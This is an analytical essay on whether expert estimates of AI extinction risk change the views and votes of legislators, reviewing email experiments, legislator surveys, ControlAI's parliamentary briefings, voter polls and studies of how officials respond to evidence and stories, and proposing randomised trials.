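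The links may explain some of the difference. Control emails linked to the think tank's website, while the others linked to a particular story or fact sheet, which is more inviting than a home page whatever the email says about AI. Webinar registrations don't have this problem, because every email offered the same webinar. Separate results for clicks, registrations and attendance would show how much of the rise depends on the links. Some security software also opens links automatically, which adds clicks to every group and makes the percentage differences look smaller.

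Clicks could be a misleading measure of an extinction estimate's effect. A subject line with "10% chance of human extinction" might get many clicks because it is strange, including from staff who forward the email to a colleague as a joke.

Offices in more professional legislatures, which have full-time staff and longer sessions, engaged much more with the emails than offices in legislatures that meet for as little as a month a year. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma here, because the legislators who most need information are the hardest to reach. Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws also engaged more, perhaps because the subject was newer to them. But the experiment did not randomize these state characteristics, so other differences between the states may explain both results.

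If novelty was the reason, the same emails would work less well now that legislators hear about AI constantly. The lack of a party difference may not have lasted either. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes how early cooperation between the parties on AI weakened as lobbying became more coordinated and legislators moved from mild measures to stricter ones.

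### What state legislators said when asked

Researchers can track clicks from thousands of legislative offices. Asking legislators for their opinions would be more informative, but only a hundred or so answer. In December 2021, as a follow-up to the emails, the same researchers invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey, and 129 offices took part, about 2%. If half of those 129 had read an expert estimate first, the smallest effect on their opinions that the survey would have had an 80% chance of detecting is 0.5 standard deviations, about ten times the effect of the climate messages on support for action.

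The survey shows where legislators stood before the debate on extinction began, though it did not randomise any messages. Jacobson and colleagues report that 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When they had to choose, 73% said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, and the rest said these risks would not be too difficult to address. Nearly all (96%) supported the "careful management" of AI, which few politicians would be likely to oppose. Offices that answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than most, and Republicans were overrepresented, at 65% of the sample compared with 54% of all state legislators.

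The parties disagreed about the form of regulation. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight or self-regulation by industry. A high estimate of extinction risk might make both parties feel more urgency without resolving this disagreement.

Legislators also ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. By contrast, the conservatives in Engagious's focus groups were not convinced by AI executives, though state legislators in 2021 may have been thinking of local employers. On ethical and social questions, both parties ranked academics second on average. If that is still true, legislators should take an estimate from AI researchers more seriously than one from a chief executive.

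Two Colorado bills offer some support for this. In 2021 the state legislature passed a law on AI in insurance pricing along party lines, after hearings with no academic witnesses. A year later it passed restrictions on facial recognition with bipartisan support, after six academics had spoken or written in favour. But ten insurance associations had opposed the first bill or asked for major changes, while only two witnesses spoke against the second, so academics may have made little difference.

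Later surveys of officials also lack random assignment. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) uses survey answers from 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT was released and the public warnings of extinction appeared in that period, so comparing the two years can't separate their effects.

### Extinction warnings in private briefings

Campaigners have not waited for an experiment to start using risk estimates. The volunteers' guide *Cheat Sheet* suggests statistics to mention when meeting lawmakers, including a "10-25% chance of civilizational catastrophe", which it attributes to the head of Anthropic. It advises volunteers to try new arguments on staff, who are candid about what works, and warns them not to read too much into a few meetings.

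ControlAI, the advocacy group that has gone furthest with legislators, briefs British members of parliament on extinction risk and asks them to sign a statement. The statement cites Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads who want the risk of extinction to be a global priority, says that superintelligent AI would endanger national security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. It gives no probability of extinction. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026, sixteen months after the campaign began, and about 48.5% of those who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

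Signing a public statement is a much bigger step than clicking. The signatures are good evidence that a warning of extinction doesn't scare politicians away from the subject, as some campaigners might have expected it to. The conversion rate doesn't measure how many signatures the briefings caused, because politicians who accept a meeting about superintelligence are likely to be sympathetic already. More than 160 meetings at a rate of 48.5% would account for only about 80 signatures, so perhaps a third of the signatories joined by email or before their meeting. Some of those who signed after a briefing would presumably have signed without one.

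A signature also doesn't show which part of the message worked. An MP may sign because of national security or because the government had promised such a law, and give the chance of extinction little thought. Members of a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI wrote the post, and they disclose the conflict of interest. They compare the campaign with eight others, including one for a referendum on leaving the European Union that signed up 87 MPs in about a year. ControlAI's pace is impressive for such an unfamiliar subject, but the campaigns had different causes and staff and ran in different decades, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a warning.

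ControlAI says that it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. lgonza breaks this down into 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices. Most of the people briefed were therefore staff, as were probably most readers of the 2021 emails.

### A trial with an extinction estimate

A researcher could repeat the 2021 experiment with two emails that differ in one sentence. Both would say leading scientists warn that AI could cause human extinction. One would add that the typical AI researcher puts the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe at 10%, the median in the latest AI Impacts survey. Both would link to the same page and offer the same webinar, so a difference in engagement could come only from the number.

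Even with all 7,300 offices, the trial could detect only a fairly large effect. If 5% of offices responded to the email without a number, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if about 6.5% responded to the email with one. Adding a third version, such as one about the Hugging Face break-in, would make each group smaller and raise the required response rate to 6.9%. There are no more state legislators to recruit, so a researcher should test two or three versions at most.

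Sending several emails to each office would help. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner did this in a 2020 experiment that used AI to write messages about topics other than AI. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes how they sent 32,398 letters about gun control, taxes and four other issues to about 7,200 state legislators. Students wrote some of the letters, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. Legislators replied to the two kinds at almost the same rate, with an overall gap of 2%.

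Kreps and Kriner counted replies, which take more effort than clicks and would suit a trial on extinction risk. Their result also favours sending the emails from a named organisation, as Schiff and Schiff did, because an office that knows how easily AI can write to it may ignore worried letters from strangers. Each office should get the same version every time, or its staff might notice that the estimated chance of extinction had changed from one week to the next.

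A question on the webinar's registration form would not show whether the number changed beliefs, because the number may change who registers. If it attracted only people who were already alarmed, their high estimates would look like an effect of the message. A small survey experiment with staff would avoid this problem. It should ask how likely they think a catastrophe is and how high a risk they would accept. An official who would accept a 2% risk and believes it is 1% may change position on hearing "10%", but one who would accept the same risk and already believes it is 30% has no reason to, even if the number lowers that estimate to 26%. The Institute for Security and Technology asked American national security professionals both questions for *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), and a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of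 global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against such risks, supported the survey.

Campaigners who brief politicians in person could run the cheapest trial. ControlAI could randomly choose which of the 650 members of the House of Commons to approach first, then count the signatures in both groups before contacting the rest. This would show how many signatures its approach causes. To test the effect of citing a probability of extinction, it could toss a coin before each meeting to decide whether to mention one. With 160 meetings and a signing rate of about half, the trial would probably detect only a difference in signing rates of 22 percentage points or more. Adding the 100 lawmakers ControlAI has met in Canada would reduce that to about 17 points, if they signed at a similar rate.

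## From survey answers to legislators' votes

Citing an expert estimate of extinction risk could change the law, and not just lead a legislator's office to click on a link about AI, in two ways. In the direct route, a legislator hears the estimate, comes to see the danger as greater, favours a law that would reduce it, and cosponsors or votes for a bill. In the indirect route, voters hear the estimate, worry more, and start to rank AI above most other issues, and legislators who notice this act to keep their seats.

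Nobody appears to have tested either route in full with an extinction estimate. But political scientists have tested most of the direct route on other topics, and two polls from June 2026 show where the indirect route is weakest.

### Do officials follow expert evidence?

Political scientists have two rival expectations about how politicians respond to unwelcome evidence. They may bend it to fit what they already believe, or they may try to get the facts right because voters and the media will hold them accountable (Political Science Now, *Does expert opinion matter to politicians?*). Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, tested these expectations in a national survey of American local and state policymakers. He showed them what experts had established about needle exchanges, the safety of genetically modified food, and rent control, including some findings that suit Democrats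 and others that suit Republicans. He compared people who saw the evidence with people who didn't, and also compared the same people's answers before and after seeing it.

Policymakers moved towards the experts' view regardless of which party it favoured. In *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, Hicks, Bondi and colleagues found the published study almost perfectly replicable, so errors in the analysis are unlikely to explain the result.

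Another experiment, described in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, gave policymakers either strong or weak evidence from real sources. For cash transfers, the strong evidence came from scholarly reviews and the weak evidence was a news story about one small programme in Birmingham, Alabama. Strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, far more than any climate message changed the public's support for action.

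In this second experiment, strong research raised support for rent control by more than a point. Lee's experts were economists, most of whom doubt that rent control works, and his respondents moved towards their view. If both results are right, policymakers may follow whichever credible evidence they saw last, including evidence supplied by a lobbyist.

Extinction estimates also differ from this evidence in what they describe. Lee's experts largely agreed about what a policy does. The AI surveys report how big a problem researchers expect, the researchers disagree widely, and their estimates don't show whether a particular law would help. A legislator needs both pieces of information:

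reduction in risk from a bill = chance of catastrophe × share of that chance the bill would remove

Suppose a legislator thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5% and that a bill on safety tests would remove a tenth of that risk, or half a percentage point. If an expert survey persuades her that the chance is 10%, the bill becomes twice as valuable to her. But if she thinks the tests would be useless, the bill has no value to her, however high she thinks the risk is.

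### Fifteen minutes on a real bill

The best evidence on the direct route comes from an experiment that dealt with the bills themselves, Zelizer's *Legislating while Learning* (2018). Zelizer worked as an unpaid intern for the bipartisan veterans caucus in an unnamed southern state legislature. He prepared one-page reports on 16 pending bills about veterans, explaining the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. He then met 76 legislators one at a time, or in one case the legislator's assistant, and told each of them about four of the bills, which he had picked at random.

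He measured cosponsorship, in which a legislator publicly adds their name to another member's bill. Legislators cosponsored 41 of the 304 bills on which he had briefed them (13.5%) and 74 of the 912 on which he hadn't (8.1%). The difference is 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 9.6. Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), an interview with Zelizer, gives the effect as one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed on a bill. Each meeting covered four bills, so gaining one extra cosponsor took only about five meetings.

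The briefings could also reduce support. One bill contained a drafting error, and Zelizer's report on it was critical. After the sponsor corrected the error, 93% of legislators who had not heard about it from Zelizer voted for the bill, and the rate was about 17 points lower among those who had. Zelizer warns against relying on a single bill that he singled out afterwards, but the result suggests that legislators were responding to the content of the briefings and not just doing the caucus a favour.

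The effect of the briefings was about the same for bills that reached a vote (5.8 points) as for those that did not (5.2 points). If the briefings had only reminded legislators that a bill existed, they should have mattered less for bills that reached a vote, which everybody would have heard about by then.

The briefings mainly moved legislators who were already inclined to agree. Zelizer measured this inclination by how many of the sponsor's other bills a legislator had cosponsored. At an average level of agreement, briefings raised cosponsorship from 5.1% to 10.7%, but at low levels they made little difference. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), his article on the experiment, therefore concludes that information also polarised the legislature. A briefing that included an expert estimate of extinction risk from AI might likewise turn legislators who already lean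 towards regulation into active supporters without moving opponents.

The briefings also affected legislators who hadn't received them. Most legislators there shared a suite with a colleague, and their assistants sat in the same room. When one legislator was briefed on a bill, the unbriefed colleague also became more likely to cosponsor it. The dissertation estimates this indirect effect at nearly 80% of the direct one, while Zelizer put it at about 60% in the later interview. Christian Fong, interviewed for the same programme, studied members of Congress who joined a committee in the middle of a term. Colleagues who had often cosponsored a new committee member's bills voted with that member about four more times per session on the committee's subjects. Persuading one well-placed committee member may therefore influence more votes than a campaigner's count of meetings would suggest.

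Veterans' bills were an easy test. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans' groups, so hardly anyone was arguing for or against these bills. Some still failed, so support alone does not get a bill passed. One would have stopped military training courses from using up students' scholarships. The idea was popular, but Zelizer thinks the bill probably died because it would have cost the state more than $200,000 a year.

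### A story about childcare

Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, tested messages supporting state spending on childcare, a subject on which the parties already disagreed. In late 2019 they invited all 7,387 American state and territorial legislators with working email addresses to take a survey, and they analysed the answers of 623, about 8%. One group read an argument for the spending. Another read a story that made the same argument through Alisha and Jason, a Denver couple who couldn't find affordable care for their two young children. A third read the argument and a shorter version of the story, and a control group read nothing.

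None of the messages increased support for the policies. On a seven-point scale, support was 0.27 points lower among readers of the story than in the control group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.21, 95% interval about −0.69 to +0.15). Readers of the story were also 0.36 points less willing to discuss the policies with colleagues, introduce them for debate or ask staff for a brief. That difference was significant before correction (p = 0.044), but Winett and colleagues had preregistered two main outcomes, and doubling the p-value to allow for that gives 0.088. The story also weakened favourable beliefs about childcare spending, with a larger effect among Republicans than among Democrats.

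The paper's title, which is about messages that backfire, may be too strong. Winett and colleagues asked everyone about the same three policies before they read anything, and average support across the sample was 4.94 then and 4.93 afterwards. If the messages had the estimated effects, the average should have fallen by about 0.12, unless the control group grew more favourable in the meantime. The legislators who read the story were probably a little less favourable from the start. Nine more Republicans per hundred in that group would produce the whole gap in support and over 40% of the gap in willingness to act. The researchers found no significant imbalance between the groups, but with about 155 people in each, their tests would often miss a difference of that size.

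The study is much better evidence that the story failed to help, since an increase of more than 0.15 points is unlikely. The same texts had raised support among the general public in the same season, regardless of party, so a message that works in a poll can evidently fail to persuade legislators.

Winett and colleagues suggest several reasons. Liberal legislators already rated their support for the policies above 6 on the scale, so it had little room to rise. Many legislatures had recently debated childcare, so members knew the arguments and had voting records to defend. Legislators also have to think about budgets, and they use stories themselves to win support, which may make them wary of other people's. All of these reasons could also apply to extinction warnings, except that few legislators have a long voting record on AI.

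### A patient against a percentage

*The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether politicians give more weight to one person's experience or to a statistic. About 300 elected officials in Chile took part, 93% of them local. In the first experiment, half read that a patient called Jorge had been treated badly at his local hospital, though only about 1% of users complained. The other half read that Jorge had received excellent care, though about 20% of users complained. Officials then rated the hospital from 1 to 10.

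Officials gave the hospital with hardly any complaints 4.3 and the one with many 6.8, so their ratings followed Jorge's experience rather than the complaints. In a separate survey of 1,325 members of the public, those who read about the bad experience gave the hospital 4.8. The officials were at least as susceptible to the story as the public.

The design can't support Cruz's conclusion that politicians ignore statistics. The story and the statistic always pointed in opposite directions, so the gap of 2.5 points is the effect of the story minus the effect of the statistic. If the statistic had an effect of one point, the story had an effect of 3.5. Without a control group, nobody can separate the two effects, as Cruz acknowledges. The percentages may also have meant little to the officials. On average, around 17% of patients in Chile's municipal health services are dissatisfied, so an official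 who knew this would find 20% unremarkable. An official who hears "10% chance of extinction" has no such average to compare it with.

A second experiment tested memory. Officials read either about Juan's bad experience with the tax authority or about the authority's percentage of complaints, answered unrelated questions, and then wrote down what they remembered. Recall was low in both groups, at 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 2 for the story and 0.59 for the statistic. In the third experiment, officials chose to read one of two newspaper stories, about wildfires or droughts. About four in five picked the drought story, whether its headline quoted a person or described the problem in general.

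### Why the results differ

| Study | Audience | Message | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Local and state policymakers | What experts had found about three policies | Opinions moved towards the findings, whichever party they suited |
| Zelizer | 76 state legislators | A report and a conversation about a bill | Cosponsorship rose from 8.1% to 13.5% |
| Winett and colleagues | 623 state legislators | A story, an argument or both for childcare spending | No significant change in support, and less willingness to act after the story |
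| Cruz | About 300 Chilean officials | A story and a statistic that contradicted each other | Ratings followed the story |

These results conflict if compared only by type of message. Facts worked in Lee and Zelizer's study, and a story worked better than a statistic in Chile, but a story had no useful effect in the study by Winett and colleagues.

The subject explains part of this. Rating a fictional hospital commits an official to nothing, and hardly any legislator wants to oppose veterans. On childcare, Republican legislators' support was about three points lower than Democrats' on a seven-point scale, and one short text had to persuade legislators despite that gap. Zelizer said in the interview that he would expect colleagues to influence each other much less on prominent, contested issues, where legislators already know more.

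Existing party positions can't be the whole explanation, because Lee found movement even on subjects that divide the parties. The messenger may explain the rest. Lee reported what experts had found, and Zelizer spoke for a bipartisan caucus that endorsed none of the bills, whereas Winett and colleagues' texts openly argued for a policy, as campaigners' messages do. Legislators may take information from the first two and recognise the third as lobbying. However, none of the four studies varied the messenger, so this explanation rests on comparing different experiments with different audiences.

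The explanation implies that the same sentence about a 10% median could help or fail depending on who delivers it. A legislature's own research staff would be in a position like Zelizer's. A campaign group that put the figure at the top of a letter demanding a ban would be in a position closer to that of Winett and colleagues, even if the figure were accurate. In the 2021 emails about AI, stories and facts raised engagement about equally, which fits the idea that stories attract attention but don't necessarily win agreement.

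### Voters who believe it but don't vote on it

Winett and colleagues conclude from their failure that if legislators resist a message, advocates could persuade constituents instead, who might then give their representatives "political permission" to change position. There is some evidence for the last step of this indirect route, from constituents to legislators. In the state Zelizer studied, House members with a median number of veterans in their districts cosponsored 14.0% of veterans' bills, compared with 7.4% for the member with the fewest. Their cosponsorship of other bills showed no such pattern. This is only a correlation, and veterans are easier for a politician to identify and court than people who worry about superintelligence.

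The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title's "don't care" is unfair, since a voter can care a good deal about their third most important issue, though politicians mainly hear about the first two.

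The published figures imply that about 2% of all voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two priorities, since another quarter thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. So about 7% of the people who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everybody else. Belief in extinction made almost no difference to whether AI was a priority. Most of the 6% of voters who ranked AI in their top two were probably thinking about something else, such as jobs.

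Suppose a campaign persuaded another 10% of voters that extinction was likely, far more than any message did in the experiments. If the new believers ranked AI as existing believers do, the share of voters naming it in their top two would rise by about 0.2 percentage points. The poll's percentages are rounded, but even the most favourable rounding gives a rise of less than one point. People newly alarmed by a message might rank AI higher than those who have believed in the danger for years, though the poll can't show whether they do.

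Support for regulation is much broader than belief in extinction from AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Of these, 78% preferred mandatory safety standards for the most advanced AI, while 8% preferred no regulation. Respondents also preferred standards to a ban on more powerful systems, by 66% to 21%, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch. The parties differed little, with 77% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats choosing standards over no regulation. This fits the focus groups in which people backed regulation without fearing catastrophe.

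Some of these majorities show weaker support than they appear to. The respondents came from paid online panels, and an off switch seems to have no drawbacks to people who have never had to design one. The "no regulation" option was also unappealing because it made users alone responsible for illegal activity. When the survey instead asked whether the government should test the most capable models for national security risks, support was 59%. Support for banning a local data centre was 57% when the alternative was a centre with no rules for its AI, but 38% when the alternative included safety rules. Legislators can learn from these results that voters want something done, but not which bill voters would defend.

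If a legislator's 100,000 voters matched both polls, about 78,000 would prefer mandatory standards, 6,000 would put AI among their top two issues, and 2,000 of those 6,000 would also think extinction likely. If she quietly helped block a safety bill, most of the 78,000 would never hear about it, and most who did would vote on other issues. If one in ten of the 6,000 noticed and switched to her opponent, she would lose 600 votes and her opponent would gain 600, moving the margin by 1.2 points. That could decide a close race, but she could ignore it in a safe seat. Unlike most voters, a company that would have to pay for the safety tests would follow every amendment.

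Small differences between the parties weaken the pressure further. If both candidates say they favour AI safety, a voter who cares about it can't use the issue to choose between them, and a campaigner has to show that one of them is less committed to it.

Low salience also helps anyone who briefs legislators in person. Few voters will punish a member for supporting a safety bill, and party leaders have less reason to impose a line on a subject that decides few elections. Zelizer's briefings worked under these conditions. If a public campaign makes AI a leading election issue, voters will put more pressure on legislators, but information alone will probably change fewer legislators' minds, particularly if the issue divides the parties as it gains prominence.

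The Argument's poll may be out of date, because it was taken before the break-in at Hugging Face became public and before the September warnings. Its editors expected opinion to move quickly once a danger stopped being theoretical. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, compared AI to abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular in advance, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that doesn't mean they would put it first themselves.

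Later polls show more concern about AI since the summer, but questions about concern can't show whether AI has become a higher priority, because someone worried about AI may be equally worried about ten other things. Repeating The Argument's question would show whether the incidents moved AI into more people's top two. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series would be a stricter check, because Gallup asks Americans each month to name the country's biggest problem without giving them a list.

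### What a single message can't show

Legislators seldom hear only one side. The studies of expert evidence and childcare gave officials one message and measured its effect, and in Zelizer's experiment nobody was lobbying for veterans. Company lobbyists would argue that an AI safety bill's tests would be expensive or would help China, and some would bring their own experts. The rent control results suggest that such counterarguments could undo much of the effect of a first message.

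Legislators also get signals from party leaders. A Republican legislator who finds a 10% estimate alarming also knows that President Trump has rejected new AI rules. Lee's respondents weighed the experts' findings in a survey, where no party leader was watching. Another of Zelizer's experiments gives some hope that discussion can soften partisanship. A bipartisan caucus of first-term legislators picked bills at random to discuss. Discussion increased support for those bills, most of all among members who were not in the sponsor's party. These members normally backed a bill less than their own record would predict, and discussion nearly closed that gap. It is unclear whether this effect would survive a president's open opposition.

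Most of these studies measured answers within minutes. Cruz cites an experiment by Graeber and colleagues in which the effect of a statistic on beliefs shrank by 73% within a day, while the effect of a story shrank by only 32%. If expert estimates fade like that, a figure quoted in January would have almost no influence on a vote in May. Winett and colleagues cite a review of 14 studies in which stories had about the same effect two weeks later as immediately. Both findings concern the public. Officials who hear a number repeatedly may remember it better, or may come to treat it as something campaigners always say. Zelizer concludes from his experiments that legislators respond to repeated messages, but nobody has tested this with a probability of catastrophe.

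Legislators also give a message more attention in a survey than they might in their ordinary work. Those who completed the childcare survey typically spent 18 minutes on it, after up to eight reminder emails and three rounds of phone calls, and the researchers excluded anyone who had spent under 20 seconds on a message. By contrast, Zelizer quotes Senator Jon Tester's complaint in 2017 that he had received a 479-page tax bill a few hours before the vote. A message that works on the 8% of legislators who finish a long survey might never reach the others. Zelizer avoided this problem because all 76 legislators he approached accepted a meeting. The meetings were short, with one page of text for each bill.

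Researchers could adapt his design to AI. A legislature's staff could brief members on real AI bills and add the experts' median estimate to a random half of the briefings. If 13.5% of legislators cosponsored a bill after an ordinary briefing, about 420 legislators, each briefed on four bills, would give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 18.5%. That is roughly the membership of three average American state legislatures. The experiment would measure an action that has a political downside, on a bill with real opponents.

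A survey of officials could first show which version of the estimate is worth such an expensive test. In November 2025 The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) ran a conjoint experiment, asking 1,713 local policymakers to choose between policies whose evidence differed in several respects at once. The same method could vary the size of the estimate, who made it, how much a law would reduce the risk and what the law would cost. Researchers could then see whether the probability still affects officials' choices when they also know the law's cost.
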